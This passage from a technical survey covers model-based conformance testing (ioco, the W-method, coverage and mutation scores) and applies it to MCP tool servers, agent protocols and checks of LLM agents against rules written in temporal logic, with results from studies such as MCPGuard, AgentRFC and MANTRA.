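Finite suites are harder to construct for ioco, because the model may permit several outputs and a conforming system needs to produce only one of them. Simão and Petrenko, in *Generating Complete and Finite Test Suite for ioco*, adapt the HSI-method to this setting. For each state where the system can accept an input (an input state), they construct a *preamble*, a test strategy that reaches the state whichever permitted outputs the system produces. The test then sends an input, observes outputs until the system stops producing them, and checks which input state the system has reached. The resulting suite is complete for implementations with no more input states than the model.

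The theorem has several other conditions, and the small model of the shop's agent fails most of them. One requires each input state to specify every input, but the agent's idle state specifies only *request*. Another requires that no single state of a conforming system can implement two of the model's input states. The model fails this condition because an implementation could merge the idle state with the state where the agent waits for order details, since both are silent and have no specified input in common.

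The modeller could repair these problems by specifying what should happen after the missing inputs. The theorem also requires every conforming system to have a state that corresponds to each input state of the model, which is harder to achieve. An agent that always asks the customer conforms but never waits for order details. An agent that looks up the order over and over conforms but never waits for the customer or for the service to carry out a *confirm*. Of the model's four input states, only the idle state has a counterpart in every conforming agent. To satisfy the theorem, the modeller would have to remove the freedom that ioco was chosen to allow.

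Simão and Petrenko also assume that the system is *input-eager*, meaning it never produces an output while an input is waiting. If a customer wrote "no" when the agent was about to call *confirm*, an input-eager agent would process the message before making the call. A host that holds new messages until the end of the agent's turn would let the call go first.

Bonifacio and Moura need much less. They prove that for any finite model and any limit $m$ on the number of states in the implementation, a finite suite exists that is complete for ioco. If the model has $n$ states after any nondeterminism has been removed, the model and a faulty implementation following the same trace can pass through at most $mn$ different pairs of states. A shortest trace that reveals a fault never repeats a pair, because cutting out the events between the two occurrences would leave a shorter trace that still reveals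 the fault. It therefore has at most $mn$ events. For the agent's seven-state model and an implementation with up to ten states, traces of up to 70 events are enough.

The problem is the number of such traces. Bonifacio and Moura construct a model for which every complete suite must have at least on the order of $\Phi^m$ tests, where $\Phi=(1+\sqrt5)/2\approx1.618$. Allowing ten more states multiplies this lower bound by about 123. Their proof uses faulty systems that each show their fault only after one particular sequence of inputs. A test can try only one of these sequences of a given length, so each sequence of that length needs its own test. They prove a lower bound of the same order under Simão and Petrenko's restrictions, so growth is still exponential in the worst case.

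Neither result gives the tester a value for $m$. For a tool server, an engineer can at least look at the variables the code stores for each order. But an agent's next output can depend on the whole text of the conversation so far, and a tester has no good reason to think that even ten thousand states would describe it.

### Coverage and mutation score

Because complete suites can be so large, testers often use simpler measures of adequacy. State coverage is the proportion of the model's states that the tests visit. Transition coverage is the proportion of transitions they take, and transition-pair coverage counts pairs of transitions that can occur one after the other.

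The single test *open, cancel* visits all three states of the service, so it achieves full state coverage. It takes only two of the nine transitions. Full transition coverage requires at least ten inputs if the tester uses a single test, because no path from N takes every transition exactly once. One possible tour is:

*cancel, confirm, open, open, confirm, cancel, cancel, open, cancel, confirm*

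The service with the forgotten "pending" flag passes this tour. The eighth input, *open*, should withdraw the pending cancellation, and the tour then sends *cancel*. The correct service and the faulty one both answer *ask*, and after that a cancellation is pending in both. The tester has taken the faulty transition and seen the correct output, but hasn't checked which state the service moved to, a check that the W-method adds.

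Transition-pair coverage would detect this fault. One of the 27 pairs is *open* in P followed by *confirm* in O, where the correct service returns *error* and the faulty one returns *done*. A suite of 21 tests covers every pair by appending every sequence of two inputs to each sequence in $A$.

Mutation testing measures a suite's ability to detect faults more directly than coverage, which measures how much of the model the suite exercises. An engineer makes many copies of the system, called mutants, each with a small deliberate change to its code. The mutation score is the proportion of mutants that fail at least one test. Some changes don't affect the system's behaviour, so the engineer has to exclude those mutants from the score because no test could detect them.

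In a simple set of mutants for the service, each mutant changes one transition. There are four possible outputs, so each of the nine transitions can have three wrong outputs, which gives 27 mutants. Each transition can also lead to two wrong states, which gives another 18. All 45 behave differently from the model.

The transition tour detects every wrong output but only eight of the 18 wrong states, so its score is 35 out of 45, or 78%. The next table compares it with the other suites. The last two columns cover services with more states than the model, so those services are not among the 45 mutants.

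| Suite | Tests | Total inputs | Transitions | Transition pairs | Mutants detected | Order can't be reopened | Fourth *cancel* deletes order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *open, cancel* | 1 | 2 | 2 of 9 | 1 of 27 | 7 of 45 | missed | missed |
| Transition tour | 1 | 10 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 27 | 35 of 45 | missed | missed |
| W-method, $k=0$ | 14 | 44 | 9 of 9 | 20 of 27 | 45 of 45 | missed | missed |
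| All transition pairs | 21 | 66 | 9 of 9 | 27 of 27 | 45 of 45 | detected | missed |
| W-method, $k=1$ | 42 | 174 | 9 of 9 | 27 of 27 | 45 of 45 | detected | detected |

The 14-test suite covers only 20 of the 27 transition pairs, but it is guaranteed to detect any faulty service with at most three states. It misses the faulty service that rejects requests to reopen an order, which the pair-coverage suite detects. So a tester can't rank these two suites by their guarantees or their coverage alone.

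Every mutant has three states, so the W-method guarantees the 14-test suite's perfect score before anyone runs a test, which makes the score less impressive. A mutation score can also be misleading if real faults come from a different fault domain than the mutants. The score is harder to measure for an agent that behaves randomly, because the same mutant may pass a test once and fail it the next time.

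Coverage is harder to interpret when the system chooses its own outputs. The agent's model has ten transitions, not counting silence. An agent that always asks the customer before doing anything else, and never double-checks a *yes*, can cover at most seven of them, because it never uses the *lookup* transition, the *details* transition after it, or the second *question*. This agent conforms to the model, but more tests can't raise its coverage above 70%. A tester who sees 70% coverage therefore can't tell whether the suite is too small or the agent exhibits only some of the behavior the model allows.

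### Evidence from realistic systems

Small examples can't show which kinds of suite find more faults in practice. Vaandrager and Melse cite an experiment by Hübner, Huang and Peleska on two more realistic systems, a ceiling speed monitor and an airbag controller. The experiment used mutation operators to insert bugs systematically, then compared $m$-complete suites from the W- and Wp-methods with conventional random testing. The $m$-complete suites were significantly better at detecting faults, including in systems outside the fault domain covered by their guarantee.

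The last row of the table is a small example of this. The service with the retry counter has five states, one more than the W-method with $k=1$ allows for, but the suite still detects it because one test sends *cancel* four times in a row. Systematic tests can be useful even if the tester's assumption about the number of states is wrong. Vaandrager and Melse suggest repeating the experiment to count how many of the detected faults lie inside their larger domain, which might explain part of the result.

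Testers can also save effort by seeking a guarantee about only part of the system's behaviour. Huang and Peleska let the tester choose which requirements to cover, each consisting of a state in the model, an input and a set of acceptable outputs. In their example, a speed monitor should apply a train's service brakes when the train goes too fast. Applying the emergency brakes instead would be acceptable, though uncomfortable for passengers, but releasing the brakes would not be acceptable.

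For the cancellation service, the most important requirement might be that *confirm* never returns *done* in N or O, because no cancellation is pending there. Other wrong answers, such as *ask*, would be a nuisance but wouldn't delete an order.

Huang and Peleska describe two ways to test such requirements. The first produces suites that only systems meeting the requirement can pass. A system that fails must differ from the model, but may still meet the requirement. In their evaluation, this reduced testing effort by 20% to 60% compared with suites that check full equivalence. The second produces suites that a system passes if and only if it meets the requirement. This makes a failure easier to interpret, but the suites are usually larger, so they recommend the first for practical use. Both approaches assume a deterministic system. Huang and Peleska justify this by saying that safety-critical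 control systems always have to be deterministic, which is not true of agents built on language models.

Besides producing smaller suites, testing by requirement helps engineers relate their tests to requirements, as standards for safety-critical control systems typically demand. After a software change, a team can also rerun only the tests for the affected requirements. This matters most when tests involve physical equipment and can't run faster than real time.

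Microsoft has used model-based testing to check documentation. *Model-based quality assurance of protocol documentation* (Grieskamp, Kicillof and colleagues, 2011) describes how the company's Protocol Engineering Team verified the documents that explain how Windows clients and servers communicate. Other companies need these documents to write software that works with Windows. The team used several test-driven methods and chose a model-based one where it was appropriate. In this kind of project, the model comes from a document that may be wrong, so when a test fails, engineers have to consider that the error may be in the document and not in Windows.

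## Conformance testing of protocol libraries and tool servers

An MCP tool server is much like older protocol software because it answers structured messages, usually without involving a language model. Model-based testing still requires a precise statement of what the software may do, which MCP's specification provides in two forms. A schema defines the fields of each message, with their types and limits. Prose documents cover what the schema can't express, such as which messages may follow which, using the capitalised keywords of internet standards: MUST for a requirement, SHOULD for a recommendation and MAY for an option.

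In the November 2025 revision, Sun and colleagues counted 120 types of object, 254 constraints on individual fields and 485 prose rules. One field constraint in the schema limits `costPriority` to between 0 and 1. A server can include this number when it asks the client for text from a language model, to indicate how much price should matter in choosing the model. One prose rule is that a server, which can ask the user questions through a form or by sending the user to a web address, MUST NOT use a mode that the client doesn't support.

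A program can check the first requirement from a single message. The second also depends on what the client has declared, so a message can match the schema and still break the rule.

### The official conformance suite

MCP's maintainers made conformance tests for SDKs available in January 2026, according to Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiering System*. Carleton of Anthropic, which created MCP, says the aim is for a client built with the Python SDK to behave identically to one built with the TypeScript, C# or Go SDK.

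A developer writes each test scenario by hand in TypeScript. The scenario acts as one side of the protocol, exchanges messages with the software under test and checks the responses. It can check only what another party to the protocol could observe, such as messages, HTTP status codes and headers, and whether a connection stays open. For a server that runs as a local process, it can also check the output stream and exit code.

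The suite has to keep up with changes to the MCP specification, which begin as Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs). Under SEP-2484, a proposal that changes observable behaviour can't become final until the suite has a scenario for it and the proposal's reference implementation passes that scenario. Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* also require a file that lists every MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD and SHOULD NOT in the proposal, with either the check that covers each statement or a reason for leaving it out.

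According to the Model Context Protocol's SEP-2484, SDK developers worked from the English text before this rule, and later tests sometimes showed that two supposedly compliant SDKs behaved differently. If a test contradicts the specification, the specification takes precedence and the test counts as a bug. The rule doesn't apply to proposals that were already final, so some older requirements may have no test.

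The maintainers also use the suite to rank SDKs, under a system that *SDKs Tiering System* (Harper and Weinberger, 2025) proposed. Tier 1 requires a 100% pass rate and Tier 2 requires 80%. The Model Context Protocol's rules exclude some tests from the pass rate, including those for experimental features and those whose correctness is still disputed.

A single pass rate can hide a large difference between an SDK's server and client sides. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* records an August 2026 audit that put the PHP SDK in Tier 3. Its server side passed all 67 tests, but its client side passed only 10 of 50, mostly because of failures in OAuth, a standard for giving software access to an account. For a team building only a server, the SDK would be much better than its tier suggests. The tier also depends on more than pass rates. When Model Context Protocol announced version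 1.0 of the Ruby SDK, the SDK passed every scenario for the two revisions it supported but was still in Tier 2.

Most of this conformance testing isn't model-based. A person reads a rule and decides which messages to send, and no program derives the scenarios from a model of the protocol's behaviour. The traceability file shows which sentences of a proposal have a check, but not which states or sequences the checks reach.

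Suppose the cancellation service had a rule that *confirm* MUST fail unless a cancellation is pending. A single check that sends *open, confirm* and expects *error* would complete the entry for that rule. The service with the forgotten "pending" flag passes this check but fails the W-method's suite, which also covers transitions that nobody thought to write a scenario for.

### What valid messages don't reveal

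Sun and colleagues built MCPGuard to find a different kind of fault in SDKs, where the SDK never enforces a constraint in the specification. They tested version 1.26.0 of the Python SDK and version 1.29.0 of the TypeScript SDK against the November 2025 revision of the specification.

MCPGuard lists the schema's constraints on each field and checks whether the SDK's definition of the message includes them. The Python SDK defines `costPriority` as an optional decimal number with no upper or lower limit. MCPGuard records this as a candidate gap, then gives the SDK a message with the value 1001. The SDK accepts the message, which confirms the gap.

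Because prose rules have no single field to compare, MCPGuard uses a language model, GPT-5.5, to check them. For each rule, it collects up to 4,000 characters of code from SDK functions that contain relevant terms, then asks the model three times whether the code lacks a required check. If most of the answers are yes, the rule becomes a candidate violation. A second stage examines the surrounding code and, where possible, runs a short exchange of messages that breaks the rule.

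| | Python SDK | TypeScript SDK |
|---|---|---|
| Schema candidates confirmed | 11 of 26 | 16 of 18 |
| Prose-rule candidates confirmed | 2 of 21 | 3 of 18 |
| Total confirmed gaps | 13 | 19 |
| Applicable official checks passed | 42 of 42 | 42 of 42 |

Seven gaps occur in both SDKs, so the 32 confirmed findings represent 25 distinct gaps. The second stage mattered most for the prose rules, where only five of 39 candidates passed. In one rejected case, the function given to the language model didn't check whether the client had completed the opening handshake. But when MCPGuard ran the exchange, an outer layer of the SDK rejected the message before it reached that function.

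Neither the official suite nor a second suite from Yaw Labs found any of the 32 gaps. Sun and colleagues give two main reasons. First, both suites mostly send valid messages, which an SDK can handle correctly even if it fails to reject invalid values. Second, a test client built on the same SDK may block an invalid value before it reaches the server. To avoid this, MCPGuard can use a separate client that sends raw messages.

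The W-method's suite for the cancellation service also misses malformed calls. It sends *confirm* in states where the call should fail, but every call has a well-formed order number. To cover malformed calls, the modeller would have to add them as inputs and specify an error in response. This needn't make the suite much larger. One bad value in one message is enough to expose most of the gaps that MCPGuard found in the schema, so a tester could write one test for each of the 254 constraints without trying long sequences.

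Programs can generate such messages. Sun and colleagues describe several schema-driven API testing tools that do similar work for web services. QuickREST and Schemathesis, for example, generate requests from a service's published schema and use them to test the running service.

It is less clear how many of the gaps violate the protocol. Of the 27 confirmed schema findings, 21 concern the format of a value, such as whether a string is a valid web address. In the current JSON Schema standard, the `format` keyword is only a description by default, so software that reads the schema doesn't have to enforce it. A sender that produces a malformed address breaks the contract, but a receiver that accepts one might not. Under ioco, the malformed message would be an input the model doesn't specify, so any response would conform. However, the SDKs' developers reproduced and confirmed the findings.

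Sun and colleagues also checked whether the gaps appear in deployed servers. They sent malformed values to 32 public servers built in TypeScript, from companies including Adobe, Google and Microsoft, and all 32 accepted malformed addresses for the client's website and icon. This probably does little harm unless a server later displays or follows those addresses.

They also sent each server a request to read a resource with a malformed address. Of the 21 servers that supported such requests, 15 rejected the address, five tried to look it up and reported that the resource didn't exist, and one accepted the request. So in most of these servers, either the developers' own code or a library checked the address where a bad one could cause trouble.

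### Generating tests from models of agent protocols

*AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) comes closer to model-based generation. It models five agent protocols in TLA+, a language for describing a system as a set of states and the steps between them. The protocols include MCP and A2A (Agent-to-Agent), a protocol that agents use to delegate tasks to each other.

They first extract the clauses that affect behaviour or security. For MCP they found 37 in eight documents, far fewer than the 485 rules that Sun and colleagues collected from a later revision. Each clause becomes a record of who acts, under what conditions and with what effect. A program turns these records into a TLA+ model that separates the protocol's own steps from accidents, such as an expired login, and from an attacker's actions.

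A model checker called TLC then explores every state that a small version of the model can reach, looking for violations of 11 security principles. One principle is that closing a session must revoke its credentials. If TLC finds a violation, it returns the steps that led to it. An adapter translates these steps into real calls and replays them against an SDK to check whether the SDK has the same problem. The MCP adapter handles seven abstract actions and the A2A adapter handles six.

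These tests differ from ioco tests, in which a *fail* means that the system did something its model forbids. In AgentRFC, the model allows the bad sequence, and the test checks whether the software allows it too. Software that reproduces the sequence may still conform, because some of the 11 principles go beyond the specifications, and software that blocks it may be stricter than the protocol requires. A2A, for example, doesn't limit which of its powers an agent can pass on to another. Zheng and Zhang therefore label each principle by whether the protocol requires it, recommends it or doesn't mention it.

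The labels are also debatable. Zheng and Zhang report that the MCP reference SDK breaks the rule that servers MUST sanitise tool outputs, because the SDK does no sanitising. But that rule applies to servers, and a developer could sanitise the outputs in their own server code.

Across the five protocols, the model checker found 33 violations of the principles. Zheng and Zhang then ran 42 tests on SDKs and reference servers and report that the tests confirmed violations in real software. They withhold the details while developers deal with the faults, so readers can't yet judge how serious they are. The models are also small, with two or three agents and two capabilities each, so checking them would miss any fault that needs more agents.

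*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) uses TLA+ in a similar way and checks which of its findings also occur in real SDKs. Some of its models that combine protocols reduce MCP to one session or one path for a tool's response. This keeps the search manageable but leaves out faults that involve two sessions at once.

The tool mcp-statecheck is closer to the loop of generating a test, running it and checking the result. According to *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks* (Patodiya, 2026), it generates sequences of protocol messages, compares the recorded traffic after normalising it, and can replay and shrink the sequences. Normalising removes differences that don't matter, which might include request numbers. Shrinking cuts messages out of a failing sequence as long as it still fails. If a random sequence of 40 calls exposed the forgotten "pending"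 flag, shrinking could reduce it to *open, cancel, open, confirm*, which a developer can understand quickly.

Comparing the traffic of two implementations saves the tester from writing a model, but it can mislead when the protocol permits more than one answer. Jaber, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *High Fidelity Models for Large Scale Stateful Services*, rejected this approach for Amazon's S3 storage service because two correct versions can give different answers to the same request, such as different errors when a request contains two mistakes. They instead wrote a model that includes all the permitted answers.

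### Removing sessions from the protocol

MCPGuard and AgentRFC tested revisions of MCP in which a connection had a state. The client opened a session by sending `initialize`, the server replied with the version and features it supported, and the client sent a notification that it was ready. Over HTTP, the server could issue a session identifier, which the client had to repeat in every request. A simple model of this behaviour has three states: before `initialize`, between the server's reply and the client's notification, and ready for use.

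The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol removed the handshake and sessions, according to its changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, which makes some rules easier to test. For example, to check that a server doesn't send questions in a mode the client doesn't support, a tester previously had to declare the right capabilities in a handshake and then trigger a question. Now one tool call can do both.

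For ordinary requests, the protocol-level model shrinks to a single state. A reply may depend on the request, the caller's permissions and the application's data, but not on earlier protocol messages. With only one state, the tester has no states to tell apart, and the W-method's suite becomes

$$T=I^{\le k+1}$$

With 20 inputs, this means 20 tests for $k=0$ and 400 for $k=1$, where $k$ is again the number of extra states.

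Testing should continue past $k=0$ after this change, because the tester should look for servers that still have a hidden state. Under the old rules, a server could reveal new tools during a session. For example, a database server might add a `query` tool to its list after the client called `connect_database`. The new revision forbids a server from changing the list as a side effect of another request. To detect a server that still does so, the tester has to call `connect_database` and then request the list, a sequence that appears only when $k$ is at least 1. The comparison should also ignore the order of the tools, since the specification only recommends a fixed order.

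The protocol still has some state. A client can open a long-lived stream of notifications, and an optional extension lets a server answer a call with a task that the client can check on, update or cancel. Modeling either feature requires more than one state.

When a server responds to a call by asking for more input, it can attach data called `requestState`, which the client sends back with that input. Because the state travels in the message, a tester can tamper with it. For the cancellation service, one useful test would repeat a call about order B20 with the `requestState` from a call about order A17. A server that accepts this data without checking it against the rest of the call might cancel the wrong order.

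### State behind a handle

With sessions gone, an application's state depends on identifiers like the order number, which *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) calls handles. In its example, a shopping server's `create_basket` tool returns the handle `bsk_a1b2c3`, which later calls to `add_item` must include.

One reason for removing sessions was that their length was unpredictable. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop clients kept one open until the user closed the program. Even with a perfect model of a server's sessions, a tester could not predict whether a shopping basket would survive until the next call. An automated survey of 1,000 open-source MCP servers found that only 2.5% stored application state by session, so most servers had little to change.

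The tester needs a separate copy of the application model for each handle. Most tests of the cancellation service can use one order at a time, but single-order tests miss faults that mix orders up. Suppose the developer stores a single "pending" flag for the whole service instead of one per order. Every test of a single order passes, because *open* clears the flag. The fault appears when a test opens A17 and B20, cancels A17 and then confirms B20. The last call should return *error*, but the faulty service returns *done* and deletes B20. A combined model of two orders has nine states and six inputs, and each further order multiplies the number of states by three.

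Handles can end up in chat logs, so Alexander advises that servers with logins check on every call whether the user may use the handle. Testing this requires two users, one of whom sends the other's order number.

Running several copies of a server creates another risk. In its announcement of the release candidate, Model Context Protocol (2026) lists as an advantage that any copy can now handle any request. This works only if the copies share their application state. Suppose the shop keeps its orders in a shared database, but a developer stores pending cancellations in the memory of whichever copy received the *cancel*. If the *confirm* reaches another copy, the service returns *error*. Tests of a single copy never show this fault. In live use, the same sequence of calls works only some of the time, so a deterministic program looks nondeterministic from outside. The tester can remove this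 uncertainty by choosing which copy receives each call and treating that choice as part of the input.

Amazon's work on S3 shows how to apply model-based testing to this kind of service. S3 has 96 operations, and the result of one often depends on earlier ones. Jaber and colleagues wrote a simple version of the service in Java as the model. Their test tool compares the real service with it, using what they describe as input-output conformance.

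A model can't predict an identifier that the service generates, so the tool gives the model the service's response along with the request. The model copies the unpredictable values, stores those that later calls will need and checks the rest. A tester could treat MCP handles the same way, taking the order number from the reply to *open* and using it in later calls.

Jaber and colleagues choose requests by dividing the possible values of each input into categories that should lead to the same behaviour. For a simplified version of the operation that retrieves a stored object, they use six yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the storage bucket exists and whether its name is valid. Only 21 of the 64 combinations are possible, since an existing bucket can't have an invalid name, for instance. If a combination requires a bucket that doesn't exist yet, a planning program finds the calls that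 will create it.

The model allows any of several errors when a request contains more than one mistake. Each implementation must then keep returning the error it chose, because customers may have written code that handles the error they saw during testing. This is stricter than ioco, which would accept an implementation that returned a different permitted error each time.

The tool runs after ordinary unit and integration tests and has stopped more than 300 potential regressions from reaching customers. But it checks one operation at a time and relies on other methods for simultaneous requests. That could be a serious gap for a tool server if several agents share a handle, as in Alexander's example of agents that research different products and add them to one basket.

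Generating sequences for an arbitrary MCP server is harder because a program must first work out which values are handles. RESTler, a web service testing tool mentioned by Sun and colleagues, infers from a service's specification which requests produce values that other requests need. MCP provides little information for this inference. As Alexander acknowledges, nothing in the protocol marks `basket_id` as a handle, and only names and descriptions connect the call that creates it to the calls that use it.

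The official suite can't fill this gap. mcpkit's *SEP-2567 — Handle Stores*, part of the documentation for a community SDK, notes that handles have no protocol-level contract and no official conformance tests. A server built on an SDK with a 100% pass rate can therefore still delete the wrong order, so the shop has to write the model of its orders itself.

### Results that change after delivery

Even if the server and SDK work correctly, the framework around the language model can alter a result before the model receives it. The official suite doesn't cover this step, because it happens after the message has crossed the connection correctly.

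Patodiya tested it in October 2026 with 18 fixed tool results, or fixtures, in four frameworks: OpenAI Agents, LangChain's MCP adapters, Google's Agent Development Kit and Microsoft's Agent Framework. For each fixture, Patodiya recorded what the framework gave to application code, what it prepared for the language model and, where possible, the request it would have sent to the model's provider. The tests didn't run a language model, and all three repetitions of each case gave the same results.

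Each test had an explicit requirement, such as being able to tell a failed call from a successful one. Patodiya counted a divergence if, at the same stage, one framework met the requirement and another didn't. Of the 14 fixtures that counted towards the main result, 13 produced a divergence. Four of those 13 involved structured values, two involved errors and seven involved richer content such as images and links. Google's framework met all the main requirements.

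The error cases matter most for the cancellation service. OpenAI's framework kept the error flag for application code but left it out of the language model's input, so the wording of the message is the model's only sign that a *confirm* failed.

The 13 divergences can't be counted as 13 bugs, because whether a result passes depends on the requirement used. OpenAI's framework failed the rich-content requirement in 21 of its recorded positions. In 18 of these, it had only added empty values for optional fields missing from the original result, and many programs would treat an empty field the same as a missing one.

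The test program also had a fault. Patodiya tested it on 12 deliberately altered results, much as mutation testing checks a test suite, and it missed one in which the texts of two documents were swapped. After a repair, it caught all 12 alterations in a new set. It also found two divergences in the original recordings that the first version had missed, raising the total from 11 to 13.

In one of the four fixtures outside the main count, the structured data had the decision "deny" but the text had "allow". A program reading what OpenAI's framework had prepared for the language model found "allow" under the default settings and "deny" with a documented option for structured content switched on. LangChain's equivalent option passed on both answers, so the program had to detect the conflict.

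## Writing a model of what an agent may do

Protocol software comes with a specification, but often the only guides to an agent's choices are a prompt and perhaps a company manual for human staff, so the tester has to write the model.

### Permitted and actual behaviour

A model of permitted behaviour defines the traces an agent may show. A description of actual behaviour would state which traces it does show, and how often. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, represent the agent as a function

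$$\pi:\mathcal H\to\Delta(\mathcal A)$$

where $\mathcal H$ is the set of possible histories, $\mathcal A$ is the set of possible tool calls and $\Delta(\mathcal A)$ is the set of probability distributions over those calls. At each step, the agent draws its next call from the distribution for the history so far.

Nobody can write this function out for a real language model, but conformance doesn't require it. If $P(h)$ is the set of calls that the model permits after history $h$, the agent's calls conform if

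$$\{\alpha : \pi(\alpha\mid h)>0\}\subseteq P(h)$$

for every permitted history $h$ that the agent can reach. As in ioco, it matters only whether a probability is zero. The shop can therefore write $P$ before it chooses a language model and keep it after switching to another. A description recovered from recorded runs would go out of date with the switch, and it would include the old agent's bad habits.

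### Rules instead of a full automaton

The seven-state model of the shop's agent is small because it covers one task and reduces everything a customer can type to *request*, *yes* or *no*. Suppose the agent had ten lookup tools and could use them in any order before acting. An automaton that tracks which tools it has used would need $2^{10}=1{,}024$ states, most of them needed only to permit acceptable behaviour, and each additional tool would double the number.

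By contrast, the rule "look up the order before cancelling it" ignores all calls except the lookup and the cancellation, so its automaton needs only three states: before the lookup, after the lookup, and violation. With ten rules like this, the tester can run a trace through each small automaton separately, without building the large one that combines them. A partial model is a collection of such rules, and it permits whatever they don't forbid, much as ioco permits any behaviour after inputs that the model leaves out.

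Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write rules of this kind in a form of linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about the order of events. MENTOR uses LTL too. Its example is a travel agent that must check the distance of a trip before booking it:

$$\neg\,\text{book}(x,y)\ \mathbf W\ \text{check}(x,y)$$

The operator $\mathbf W$, "weak until", means that the agent may not book a trip from $x$ to $y$ until it has checked the distance between them. If it never books the trip, it never has to check. The rule applies to each pair of cities separately, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal.

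Other rules constrain a call's arguments. The travel manual permits business class only if the user has an urgent reason and no economy seat is available. The acceptable value of the cabin-class argument therefore depends on the user's request and the results of earlier calls.

An agent that does nothing would satisfy all of these rules, so a partial model also needs rules for what the agent must achieve. In the travel example, $\mathbf F\,\text{booked}(x,y)$ requires a successful booking at some point before the run ends. As Elkoussy and Perez point out, a program can't decide such a rule partway through a run, because the missing event may still come. The tester therefore has to set an end to the run, such as a maximum number of tool calls.

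Checking only the final result would be too lax. Elkoussy and Perez compare two runs in which an agent gives the same correct answer to a question about some code, once after searching for the file and reading it, and once from memory without calling any tool. Similarly, the shop's database looks the same after a cancellation whether or not the customer agreed to it.

### The confirmation rule as an automaton

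Under the shop's rule, the agent may confirm only after the customer says yes. The customer's answer isn't a tool call, so the trace also has to include messages, which the adapter labels. The automaton below follows a single order number. Events without a column leave its state unchanged.

| State | *question* | *yes* | *no* | *confirm* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, no agreement | go to B | stay in A | stay in A | violation |
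| B, question asked | stay in B | go to C | go to A | violation |
| C, customer agreed | go to B | stay in C | go to A | permitted, go to A |

The next table grades two short traces about order A17, starting in state A.

| Step | First trace | State afterwards | Second trace | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *request* | A | *request* | A |
| 2 | *question* | B | *question* | B |
| 3 | *yes* | C | *no* | A |
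| 4 | *cancel* | C | *cancel* | A |
| 5 | *confirm* | A | *confirm* | violation |

The first trace passes, but the second fails at step 5, and nothing the agent does later can change that result. Both contain the same tool calls in the same order, so a grader that read only tool calls couldn't distinguish them.

A shorter rule, $\neg\,\text{confirm}\ \mathbf W\ \text{yes}$, would miss some violations because it permits everything after the first *yes*, including a *confirm* after the customer has changed their mind. The automaton returns to A after a *no* and after each *confirm*, so one *yes* covers only one cancellation. If the customer agrees to cancel A17 but the agent confirms B20, the copy of the automaton for B20 is still in A and reports a violation.

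A second rule can require the agent to finish the job:

$$\mathbf G(\text{yes}\to\mathbf F(\text{done}\lor\text{no}))$$

Here $\mathbf G$ means "always". After every *yes*, the service must report *done* or the customer must withdraw. An agent that responds to every *yes* with another question conforms under ioco, but it fails this rule if the conversation ends with the order still open.

### Turning a manual into tests

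Writing such rules for a long manual takes time and expertise. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) automates most of this work. The program splits a manual into sections, links those that refer to each other and samples a few at a time, favouring sections that earlier tests haven't covered. GPT-5.4 then writes a scenario for the sampled sections, with a request to the agent and the facts of the case, such as whether a monitor is in stock.

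The language model next produces two formal versions of the same text. One is a list of checks on the trace, such as whether the agent made a required call, avoided a forbidden one or made two calls in the required order. The other is a "world model", which gives each tool a precondition and an effect. Either may contain mistakes, so MANTRA compares them using an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once.

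The solver first looks for a trace that passes the checks but breaks a precondition in the world model. In one example, the checks required the agent to look up the inventory and assign a warehouse worker, but didn't specify which came first. The solver returned a trace that assigned the worker first. A language model then added the missing rule to the checks, requiring the inventory lookup to come first.

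The solver also searches for a trace that the world model permits but that fails exactly one check. Such a check may be too strict, and a language model decides whether to remove it. Both searches cover traces of up to 16 calls, so they can't find conflicts that appear only in longer traces.

Of 703 generated cases, 285 remained after these searches and a manual review. They cover six domains, including hardware procurement, airline cabin safety and retail customer service, with up to 148 tools each. Anand and colleagues found no case in which the language model had made the same mistake in both formal versions. But they discarded cases that the program couldn't repair in five rounds. They report that unresolved conflicts came mainly from ambiguity in the manuals, so the remaining tests probably over-represent the clearer rules.

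They ran each test five times on agents built with six small or mid-sized language models. Qwen3.6 did best overall, but none of the six reached very high compliance. Results also varied between runs. In the retail tests, the agent using GPT-OSS passed 42% of individual runs but passed all five runs on only 19% of the tests.

| Type of failed check | Share of 10,895 failures |
|---|---|
| A required call never happened | 58% |
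| The agent made a forbidden call | 20% |
| A call that an order rule refers to never happened | 18% |
| The calls happened in the wrong order | 2% |
| Every option in an either-or check failed | 1% |

The 2% for wrong order excludes cases where an agent skips the earlier step entirely, so agents may break order rules more often than it suggests. If an agent installs software without ever running the security scan that should come first, the failure counts as a missing call. One mistake can also fail several checks. In a retail test, a customer wanted to swap an item in an order that could no longer be changed. The Qwen3.6 agent made six lookups and left the order alone. Two other agents made one lookup and tried to change the order, failing both the checks for the missing lookups and the check that forbade the change.

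Anand and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.6 did well in the airline and retail domains because it always looked something up before changing anything. That can't be the whole explanation, since the agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 4 also did this in the retail tests. The number of lookups may matter more. In the retail runs that passed, Qwen3.6 averaged 4.1 lookups, while the other models each averaged between 1.8 and 2.6.

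### Generating the solution before the task

A tester can generate a correct solution and then write a task to match it, instead of stating everything an agent may do. *Evaluating LLMs on Sequential API Call Through Automated Test Generation* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes StateGen, a program that does this from a state machine of the API, the set of calls that a piece of software offers. Each state records data such as stored items, and each call changes the state.

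StateGen builds a sequence one call at a time from the calls that are valid in the current state. It gives priority to a call that uses data from an earlier call if it hasn't tried that pair before. This is similar to transition-pair coverage, but the paired calls share data and can have other calls between them. StateGen may also add an if-else branch. It runs the finished program to record the correct result, and two language-model agents turn the program into a task description, with one writing and the other criticising.

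For the cancellation service, the program might open an order, cancel it and confirm. The description would specify those steps, and the expected result would be a database without the order.

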